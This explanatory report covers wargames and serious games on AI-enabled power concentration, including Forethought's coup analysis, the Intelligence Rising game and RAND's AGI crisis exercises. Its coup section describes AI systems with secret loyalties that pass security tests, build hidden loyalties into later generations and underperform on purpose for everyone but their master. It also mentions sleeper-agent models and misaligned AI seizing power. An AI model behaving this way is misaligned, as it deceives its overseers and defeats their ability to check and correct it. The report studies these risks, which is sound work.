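# Wargames and other serious games on AI-enabled power concentration and human agency

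## What is being studied, and how a serious game studies it

People play serious games mainly to learn, teach or study something. Nuclear strategists have long used them to think through hypothetical wars. Researchers, think tanks and governments have since played similar games about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these bear on whether AI could concentrate power in very few hands and what people and institutions could still do about it. Designers made most of the published games to study AI races between states, security crises or the loss of control over AI systems, so the evidence about power in them is a by-product and easy to overstate.

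AI-enabled power concentration occurs when AI makes possible a large shift of political, economic or military power to a few people or organisations. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The paper reserves the word "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions. AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An emergency government that used AI to rule by decree for a year and then lost an election would not meet the third condition.

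Specialists take the prospect seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and let them see one another's reasons between rounds. The panel ranked power centralisation among the five most severe risks. It was also one of five risks that the panel gave a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures summarise beliefs. The definition of catastrophic harm is also broad, covering both a financial loss of more than $100 billion and the collapse of democracy worldwide.

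Power could concentrate if a small group seized it, if one state or company came to dominate, or if people in general slowly lost influence.

### Seizure by a small group

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. AI that could do the work of all these people would remove a would-be ruler's need to win them over. The report draws three risk factors from this argument.

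The first is AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, meaning that it gives their orders priority. This can happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's examples, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which prevails when the two conflict.

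AI systems may also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that runs them and passing security tests while working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI does the company's research, the chief executive could have each generation of systems build the hidden loyalty into the next, until a compromised generation reaches the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In its April 2025 report, however, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that an insider would struggle to plant it in a prominent system unnoticed.

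The remaining factor is exclusive access to the best AI capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. It does not require any AI in the army. Rising costs, AI research that speeds itself up and government centralisation could reduce the number of leading AI projects. Within each project, security rules could shut out ordinary employees while the chief executive or head of state demands an exemption, and automation could replace the human researchers who now need access to do their jobs.

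The factors also reinforce one another. An obedient AI workforce inside a company can plant secret loyalties without any human seeing it. A head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal system can help its master fully while underperforming for everyone else, which in effect gives the master exclusive access.

All of this depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, and the two loyalty factors also depend on governments and armies having deployed such AI. A fully robotic army isn't necessary, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stood aside. The AI need not be under control either. A coup leader might win with the help of misaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend, and later lose power to it. Considerable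 historical evidence supports the premise about human cooperation, but the steps from there to a successful coup are conditional forecasts. The report's scenarios illustrate those steps without assigning them probabilities.

A coup in one country would also leave a good deal of power elsewhere. Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today.

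### Dominance by one state or company

A state or company could also become dominant without breaking any law, simply by being ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the risk that a country or company at the technological frontier makes a temporary advantage permanent by growing faster than its rivals and seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more violent version, in which the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable humans) uses it to stop every other AI programme by force.

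A few companies already control some of the inputs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the hardware and processing time on which AI systems run. A company with a large market share is still some way from being able to override a government. 80,000 Hours also lists developments that would spread power out again: the feedback loop in AI research might fizzle out, letting those who are behind catch up, or commercial competition might keep strong models available to everyone.

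A state's dominance abroad can be followed by a coup at home. The state that wins the AI race has built a single system worth stealing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "snap coup" for what could follow if an engineer or a hacker had put a back door into that system.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the slow route, no one has to set out to take power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think implicit control matters more. These systems run on human labour and thought, so they break down if people are neglected too badly. The effect of this dependence is hard to judge because every society has had it. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds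 of control weaken together. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

In the economy, people would lose influence by losing wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour about 60%, so firms mostly serve people who earn their money by working for firms. When AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere, and so does the purchasing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to competitors that don't. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance. Oil-rich "rentier" states, which need little tax from their citizens, suggest what happens when that dependence fades. Automated police and armies would also remove the officer who refuses to fire. In culture, harmful ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so they tended to disappear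 along with the communities they ruined. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to one another would escape that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to keep another in check can move the problem instead of solving it. If a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, for example, citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue, so their economic weakness becomes a political one. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share in decisions but may grow richer, which hides the loss. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs.

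Gradual disempowerment fits the label "power concentration" loosely. A few owners of AI might gain the power that everyone else loses, but all humans, including those owners, might also lose power to AI systems.

The main objection comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in this account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the technology arrived, and the path would branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They consider whether humans would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies which gain from automation would use their growing wealth to shape the policy and public opinion that might stop it. The dispute is therefore about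 whether resistance would grow faster than people lose the means to resist. Jedlička's historical parallels show that societies have redirected technologies before, but they cannot show that societies would do so under the condition at issue, when their rulers no longer need their labour.

### Human agency

Human agency is the practical ability of people, alone or through institutions, to make, contest and reverse decisions that matter. People can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a parliament might be able to contest a contract for military AI by debating it, but not to reverse it once the old army is gone.

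*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. The same is true of agency, and the forms of power concentration affect it differently. After a successful coup, one person has more agency than any previous ruler, while courts, legislatures and nearly everyone else have lost theirs. Humans still steer the future, but only in the sense that one of them does. If a single democratic state came to dominate the world, its citizens and institutions might keep their agency while those of other countries lost it. Under relative disempowerment, individuals may have more choices in daily life than ever and parliaments may still sit, while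 humanity as a whole loses control over its future.

People can hand a decision to a machine without losing agency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They consider disempowerment permanent when no realistic way back remains. A fairly practical test for a game is therefore whether any player still had a way to undo what had happened.

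### One turn of a game

Here is an invented example of a turn. A facilitator leads the run, which is one complete playing of the game with one group. The facilitator reads out the scenario, which is set in 2029, when a company's newest AI system can do the work of the company's research staff. Four players take the roles of the president, the company's chief executive, the chair of a legislative committee and the general in charge of a new drone force.

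Each player has an aim and some private information. The chief executive knows that the new system is far better than the version on sale. The general knows that the drones' software does not specify whose orders to follow if the president and the courts disagree. The other players know neither fact and will learn them only if they ask the right questions or strike the right bargains.

Then the players act. The president, citing national security, orders the company to give her office sole use of the system. The chief executive complies but secretly keeps a copy. The committee chair calls a hearing, and the general waits.

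In adjudication, the organisers' control team, which wargamers call the white cell, considers all these actions together and decides their results using fixed rules, dice, expert judgement or a computer. It might decide, for example, that the hearing exposes the president's order but misses the copy, and the players must accept that result. To start the next turn, the facilitator describes the new situation and may add an "inject", a new event that puts the players under pressure, such as news that a rival state has built a comparable system.

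After the last turn, the players hold a debrief in which they explain what they were trying to do and what they believed about one another. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), an article on wargames and nuclear crises, calls this step analytically essential, particularly for a game that people play only once or twice, because how and why players decided matters as much as what they decided. In the example, the general might reveal that he would have refused an unlawful order from the president, which the written orders don't show because nobody had asked him.

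The outcome depends a good deal on the white cell's judgment. If its members had thought legislatures had little power, the hearing would have failed, and the same four choices would have left the president in a much stronger position.

### Kinds of game

Panda and Reddie divide wargames by purpose. Some are meant to educate and train, and they succeed if the players learn something, whether or not the scenario was likely. Others are meant to answer a question. Researchers use exploratory games to find out which options people see when they face a new problem, where they get stuck, and what they overlook. Another kind, increasingly common, is designed to be run many times so that analysts can draw inferences from the pattern of results. Only this last kind can strictly test a hypothesis. To learn whether a stronger legislature makes a seizure of power less likely, a researcher would have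 to run the game many times with a strong legislature and many times with a weak one, keeping everything else the same. A single exploratory run can show that experienced people found a certain path plausible enough to take, but not how often they would take it.

Games also differ in form. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and talk through an unfolding scenario. They may all be on the same side, for instance as members of one cabinet. In a wargame, people with opposing aims make decisions and face the consequences. A rule-based wargame specifies in advance which moves are legal and what each one does. Games range from free discussion to fixed rules, and *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, classifies them along this continuum partly by how much creativity players and adjudicators have. At the open end, players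 describe any action they like in ordinary language, and an adjudicator judges what would result.

Fixed rules make runs comparable, but the designer must decide beforehand what it takes for, say, a coup to succeed, and the players can then only rediscover the designer's theory. An open game lets players try things the designer never thought of, but the result depends on the adjudicator's opinion.

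### Why researchers use games here, and what to ask of them

When history supplies plenty of cases, a researcher can count them. Panda and Reddie explain that games appeal to nuclear strategists because there has been no interstate nuclear war to observe. Researchers studying AI and power have a similar problem. They have many coups to study, but those coups depended on human soldiers, and the question is what changes when a coup does not.

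The outcome also depends on how actors respond to one another. Whether a chief executive can keep the best AI for himself depends on what his board, employees, government and competitors do when they find out, which in turn depends on what they expect from him. A single author writing a scenario must imagine all these reactions alone and may leave some out, as Jedlička argues the literature on gradual disempowerment does. A game assigns the opposing roles to players who have a reason to oppose him. Panda and Reddie add that players' decisions have consequences within the game, which arguably makes it a more realistic setting than a survey.

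This reasoning applies better to some subjects than others. A coup or a race is a contest among a few identifiable actors over a short period, so a small group can play it in a day. Gradual disempowerment happens through millions of hiring, buying and voting decisions over years, and no one would recognise any of them as decisive. A game can compress those years into a few turns, but the facilitator then has to announce the gradual loss of human influence, and the players only react to it.

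A reader can compare exercises with such different aims and forms on the subject of power by asking the same three questions of each. The first is who ended up controlling the decisive AI systems, meaning who could in fact direct them, whether or not they were the legal owner. The second is which people could still change the outcome when play stopped, and by what means. The third is what institutions such as legislatures, courts, regulators, armed forces and company boards did, and whether those that did nothing had a player. If no one played the courts, their absence from the after-action report (the organisers' written account of the exercise) reflects the casting and is not evidence that courts would have been powerless.

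## Intelligence Rising, a game of competing states and AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams playing the United States, China and large technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. It grew out of role-plays that Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and other researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in July 2017. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the game over the following years and ran it for students, think tanks, insurers and AI companies. They wanted to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Teams spend much of the game trying to gain control of the technology or to stop others from getting it, although power concentration was not the designers' subject.

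### From free role-play to fixed teams

At first, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, who played ministers, generals, executives, campaigners, academics and officials of bodies such as the UN. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated and took private and public actions, and the facilitator then described how the world had changed. One game, with players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and a mostly contented population. AGI had reportedly arrived, and confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75% across in-game sources.

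This freedom made it hard to find patterns across games, so the designers wrote a semi-structured version with eight roles. Each of the two governments had a president and a defence chief, and each of two companies, Tencent and Google's parent Alphabet, had a chief executive and a head of AI research. The designers' questions included how states and companies would treat each other as AI generated and consolidated more wealth, and how states would decide whether to use AI for social control.

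Two design workshops in Oxford, in 2019 and 2020, turned this into a full game, and the team then made an online version because of the pandemic. There are now five versions for different audiences, according to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*. The companies in the game have changed with the industry. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a news report from March 2025, mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as typical company teams and gives a playing time of four to five hours.

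### How a game works

Most of the published evidence comes from the online version, which groups later also played in person. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI research capacity, or "talent", which represents researchers, data and compute together. In their introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers ask players to act as the government or company they represent would.

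A turn covers two years and begins with negotiation. Each team then makes two kinds of decision without knowing what the others have decided.

A team first divides its talent among research projects. A "technology tree" shows which advances it needs before it can attempt others. One lane of the tree covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. As teams advance, they unlock products and capabilities such as autonomous weapons or automated discovery of software flaws. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for every unit of talent it had put into a project, so a company with more talent usually advanced faster but could roll badly. The fourth and highest level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It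 can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI tools that together can do most things.

Each team also chooses two policy actions, describes them in its own words and backs them with points from its scores. A government might subsidise chip factories, propose a treaty or hack a company. With only two actions, teams must choose what to attend to, and a president who uses both on re-election does nothing about AI that turn.

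Teams can keep research and policy actions secret from one another. The facilitator resolves secret actions in private, so a company can sign a treaty and break it in the same turn.

All actions take effect at the same time. The facilitator judges what each one achieves, based partly on the points committed to it and often on a dice roll. New AI products bring "concerns", harmful side effects that reduce a shared score for global stability unless a team spends effort addressing them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the designers' example, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

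A team can win by gaining a decisive lead in one of its scores or by deploying radically transformative AI. If a team deploys, a final dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and the odds are better if teams have done the necessary safety research. When several teams deploy in the final turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. The facilitator then narrates what happens to the world.

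### One game, from China's side

Gruetzemacher facilitated an online game, and the players afterwards wrote down what they had done and why. Two people played the US government, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The China player had played before and had asked for the role. He expected the others, who came from an AI safety training programme, to be kind people who wanted a happy ending. He planned to outmanoeuvre them, partly for fun and partly to teach them to be cautious about cooperating with ruthless actors.

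He first chose which of the four scores to compete on. A team won if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in any one of them for a round. China started with five cyber points and the United States with four, so he dropped his idea of building up AI and put his secret actions into cyber power, which other teams would also find hard to trace. In public, he spent soft power to make China look reasonable. He announced that China was worried about the speed of AI development and would act responsibly if the Americans shared their intellectual property and methods, but would otherwise have to concentrate on catching up.

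The US team wanted a treaty, and over about six years of game time the players negotiated the "Singapore Agreement", under which each government would stop its own company's research into new AI capabilities, and safety research would be public. The agreement had no arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, continued their research. As concessions, China gave up cyber points to monitor Tencent and backed down in a confrontation off Taiwan after each side had sunk one of the other's ships. Then the China player, rewriting a draft in a hurry, left out a clause that would have banned hacking and taken a cyber point from him, and the US player signed without noticing. The China player described the omission as neglect, though he also listed it among his sneaky moves.

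China's cyber lead soon meant that it could win the game outright. The US team quietly told Alphabet that it would tolerate research into cyber weapons, even though this breached the US team's own treaty. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He did it in the open because he hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The US team had already used both its actions and could not intervene.

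China now had a respectable reason to attack. It used three points of military power to strike Alphabet's headquarters and seven points of cyber power to damage the company's servers and hold off the US armed forces. Alphabet had only one die left to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The US team also tried to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but its roll failed, which the facilitator narrated as Congress failing to pass the bill. A newly elected American president then used nuclear weapons against China's technology industry. The coalition survived because its cyber power was spread across many places. China spent years checking the safety of a set of comprehensive AI services, passed the final safety roll, and used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

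This ending was a success on the safety roll, but it was also a case of extreme power concentration. China controlled the decisive system, and no other team could reverse the result. The one legislature that mattered was represented only by a dice roll.

The players doubted parts of the story. Gruetzemacher thought that a real company would have kept such research secret. The China player felt that the game gave a few central people too much influence and let them foresee the effects of their actions too clearly. One of the Americans complained that either one team could win or everybody could lose. He had pursued cooperation because he liked the idea, though the rules didn't reward it. Some of the players' drive for dominance therefore came from the scoring.

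### How the designers studied 43 games

How a single game goes depends a good deal on who plays. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. However, its data are the recollections of three people, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who facilitated all the games between them. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any, led the work of collecting their recollections.

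After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms, and the facilitators then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three men then sorted all their answers into named groups together, using virtual sticky notes. They arrived at five insights they all agreed on, twelve recurring patterns of play and eight areas in which their thinking had changed.

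When Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that something happened "often" or "in most games", they are therefore giving a facilitator's judgement. They did not count, for example, how many of the 43 games ended in nationalisation. A few of their findings are closer to counts. Compute was the leading reason for China's actions towards Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. The finding about delay probably deserves more trust than most of the others, because people remember that something never happened more reliably than they remember what proportion of the time it happened.

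Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because they exchanged lessons throughout the four years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

### Who can steer AI development

One of the five agreed insights is that very few companies, and the states that govern them, have far more power than anyone else over how AI affects society. In 2019 the designers attributed this mainly to talent. Leading researchers had gathered at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its breakthroughs attracted more. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that rivals could catch up. Compute then became the dominant factor, and even start-ups that had raised enormous sums seemed to need partnerships with companies like Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet to get enough of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect the leading laboratories to keep finding and exploiting whatever input gives them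 an advantage.

All of this evidence comes from the AI industry. Players could hardly have discovered that power was concentrated, because the designers had given nearly all of it to four teams before play began. The early free-form games partly tested that choice of teams. The designers tried other teams and found that actors with neither advanced AI research nor direct authority over it had few actions available and seldom changed the outcome. This supports the choice to some extent, but the facilitators who decided what those weaker actors could achieve shared the designers' view of the world.

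The games are more informative about what people do once power is unequal. Compute became a source of conflict in most of them, and the designers added a mechanism to model compute separately after one participant requested it. China sometimes blockaded Taiwan or seized TSMC's chip factories, which set Western companies back considerably and could help China if it restarted production. The facilitators thought these disruptions slowed AI progress and created mistrust but did not stop the race.

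Players often objected to one scenario, in which a single company grew so rich that it could "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have been right about how markets work, or may have found it hard to imagine something so unfamiliar, even though the East India Company once achieved comparable dominance. If players dismiss an outcome as absurd, they are unlikely to pursue it or guard against it, so its rarity in the games is weak evidence of how likely it is.

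### States that react and treaties that fail

Governments usually lagged behind the companies. Some government players still focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even while companies pursued large-scale job automation or radically transformative AI. Strong early safety measures did not always last, because players moved on to other goals in later turns. Governments mostly made policy in response to harms that had already appeared, and this delay nearly always reduced global stability.

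The designers built much of this into the game. Companies were meant to race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. Playing the game also showed that government teams seldom did either, even though at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players may have lacked ideas, as the facilitators believe, or two actions every two years may have been too few.

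Cooperation was difficult because advanced AI promised such large gains in money and power that every strong team had a motive to develop it first. Companies raced one another when governments left them alone. More commonly, states competed through companies by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, often after taking over the companies.

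Teams tended to negotiate seriously only near the end of a game, under time pressure, and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both the United States and China. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. The three facilitators say that watching this happen has made them considerably more worried about war over AI.

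### Who gives the companies their orders

Teams generally split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often acted as one team, with their players sitting and planning together even though the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The US government had to persuade its companies to cooperate, often by offering benefits such as favourable regulation. American companies also hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. Audits could have exposed this, but players rarely prioritised them.

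In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for government resources, and they often did the research in secret. A secret deal like this gives a government new military force before outsiders can object.

By the middle of a game, players tended to set up joint organisations for safety research or AI development. Towards the end, governments often tried to take fuller control. China could nationalise Tencent or Baidu easily, and often gained from it. Nationalisation was harder for an American government because the facilitator might roll dice to represent opposition in Congress, or match the government's soft power against the company's to represent a legal challenge. Complete nationalisation was therefore less common in the United States, where the usual result was a public-private partnership.

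In many of these partnerships, the company kept the final decision on whether to deploy radically transformative AI, while the state kept control of the armed forces that would protect the company. The US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the facilitators regard as a way for federal agencies to take control of companies critical to national security. They think this was because companies had gained so much money and influence by the later turns.

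The difference between the two countries partly reflects the facilitators' assumptions. They reasonably expected Congress and the courts to resist nationalisation, so they made it harder for the American team. But nobody played Congress or the courts, so a dice roll decided whether a takeover was blocked or went through, and nobody could approve one with conditions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, the most effective answer to the coordination problem they saw in the games. They advise governments to assess it early and to prepare legal options with ample safeguards. Nationalisation ends a race between companies inside one country, but it also puts their systems under a single government, which is one of the conditions Forethought associates with a coup by a head of state. The study does not examine how governments in the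 game treated their own citizens after nationalising companies, so it offers no evidence on whether such safeguards would hold.

Ordinary people had a say mainly through US elections, and no one played the voters. Every second turn, the facilitator rolled dice to decide the presidential election, taking into account factors such as unrest over unemployment, the economy and foreign interference. AI became the decisive issue in only a few games, and only at the end. The facilitators mostly treat elections as a disruption. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and broke up earlier agreements, while the Chinese team could keep to one strategy. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he saw the same sensitivity to changes of power in real American politics. Yet elections were also one of the few ways people outside the four teams could have reversed a policy,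 and the game gave players little reason to value them for that.

### What the better endings had in common

Games went better when states coordinated instead of competing, whether by sharing research, working together on safety or adopting common regulation. Pausing development before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services also often helped, because it left time to verify that the technology was safe, though the facilitators concede that this may be less realistic. No team that already had the technology delayed deployment for safety reasons, which suggests that a pause is easier to agree on before anyone reaches that point.

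In almost every game, at least one team pushed for AI safety, though sometimes only from halfway through. This often moved the game in a safer direction but did not guarantee a good ending. Players had the best chance of one when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and signed treaties with rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled a die to decide whether the AI was safe.

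"Better" here means that the world avoided war and unsafe AI, even if power ended up in very few hands. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, particularly if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They consider such guarantees critical wherever a single AI system becomes dominant, because a state that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack before its rival can deploy the system.

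Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss the risk that one side will break such a guarantee once it has the dominant system. They think that preventing this would require the parties to cooperate on technical safeguards inside the AI and let others check that these were in place, which would mean opening up their most sensitive security projects to an unprecedented degree. The agreement would also protect governments from one another but give citizens no protection from their own government.

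### Missing players and other limits

The same three men helped design the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the study, and they note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, reached largely by word of mouth. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk.

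This background matters most for the findings about China. Chinese teams typically came across as responsible, predictable and serious about safety. But many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and even US citizens struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The findings therefore reflect how mostly Western players imagine a Chinese government would act, which may differ from how one would act in reality.

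The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would feel how quickly things might change and the political setting would stay familiar. They were later dismayed that real progress had followed the game more closely than their own forecasts. But fast progress puts slow institutions at a disadvantage, and a game with slower progress might have given legislatures and courts more to do.

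The only companies played by teams are large ones. Start-ups appear as external shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that small companies were producing much of the most innovative AI. They also found the rise of openly available models hard to represent. Both limitations could make the game exaggerate concentration.

The usual teams contain no legislators, judges, regulators, journalists, trade unions or voters, and no country apart from the United States and China. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had concentrated on powerful actors at the expense of marginalised ones, and noted that other role-plays had represented such perspectives well. By 2025 the designers were defending the small set of actors, arguing that additional ones might make little difference in reality, though they also thought a larger wargame with many more would be prudent. One participant's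 home-made version, in *AGI development role-playing game*, keeps the two governments and two companies and adds a team for the "AI Alignment Community", the researchers who try to make AI pursue its developers' intentions, but has no team for the public.

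## RAND's exercises for a simulated US National Security Council

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises US policymakers, runs "Day After AGI" exercises on how a single government might spend the first days of an AI crisis. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a government team takes two policy actions for every two years of game time. Participants in RAND's exercises play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which cabinet-level officials meet without the president to agree on what to recommend. The players are all on the same side, and there is no winner. The exercises bear on power concentration because players have to say how far the state should go in helping, directing or shutting down AI systems that it mostly does not own.

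RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* sets out the one question its staff wanted to answer, which is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. The initiative's exercises use an older RAND method. RAND had used exercises called "The Day After ..." to study nuclear proliferation. It then ran them with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry for *Strategic Information Warfare*, a study of conflict waged through information systems.

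### A two-hour meeting

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the exercises. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. Infinite Potential is RAND's name for the platform that supports and administers the exercises.

The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis, and they can ask questions. They discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and settle on advice for the president. RAND asks only for light role-play. Players should represent their office's interests but need not defend them at every point or imitate anyone who has held the job.

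In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also "backcast", working out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. Events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little.

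The exercises involve almost no adjudication. RAND's designers write both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn can't affect the second. No one plays the president, so a run ends with a recommendation and the players never learn whether it would have worked. The exercises can still show how people reason about a crisis, what they ask for and where they disagree.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who observed it later review the notes for the key issues on which players' advice depended, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that players thought the government should have. Notes taken during play are a more reliable record than the recollections used in the study of Intelligence Rising. The analysts still have some room for interpretation, because they count needs that a discussion only implied as well as those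 that players stated.

By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, or more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations. The after-action reports on individual scenarios are based on four to ten runs each. Researchers at RAND Europe have used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

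Girven says explicitly that the purpose of the exercises is preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI could have very large effects, but that nobody knows which ones. They therefore doubt that the US government will deal with these effects mainly by making policy in advance, and think policy is more likely to develop in response to crises and incidents. A government can still prepare by finding out now which questions its officials would need answered, which tools they would look for and which plans they would want to have ready.

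This reasoning is sensible, but it affects what the exercises can produce. Analysts who search a discussion for missing capabilities and playbooks end up with a list of things the government should build. A player who thought the government should have less power over AI would have trouble getting that view onto the list.

### Two Moonshots: a rival's programme and a company's request

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. With the usual 10 to 16 players per run, between 60 and 96 people would have taken part.

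In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it claims amounts to AGI, and asks for direct support.

The players first had to decide whether to believe claims about AGI from two sources with a stake in the matter. China's timetable implied that AGI was achievable within a year, and the company's request depended on its own definition of AGI and its own test results. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to check such claims, at home and abroad, and to judge quickly whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

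Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to let AI companies use proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Their recommendations on China ranged from obstructing its progress or speeding up America's to seeking an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant the United States gave up some of its lead.

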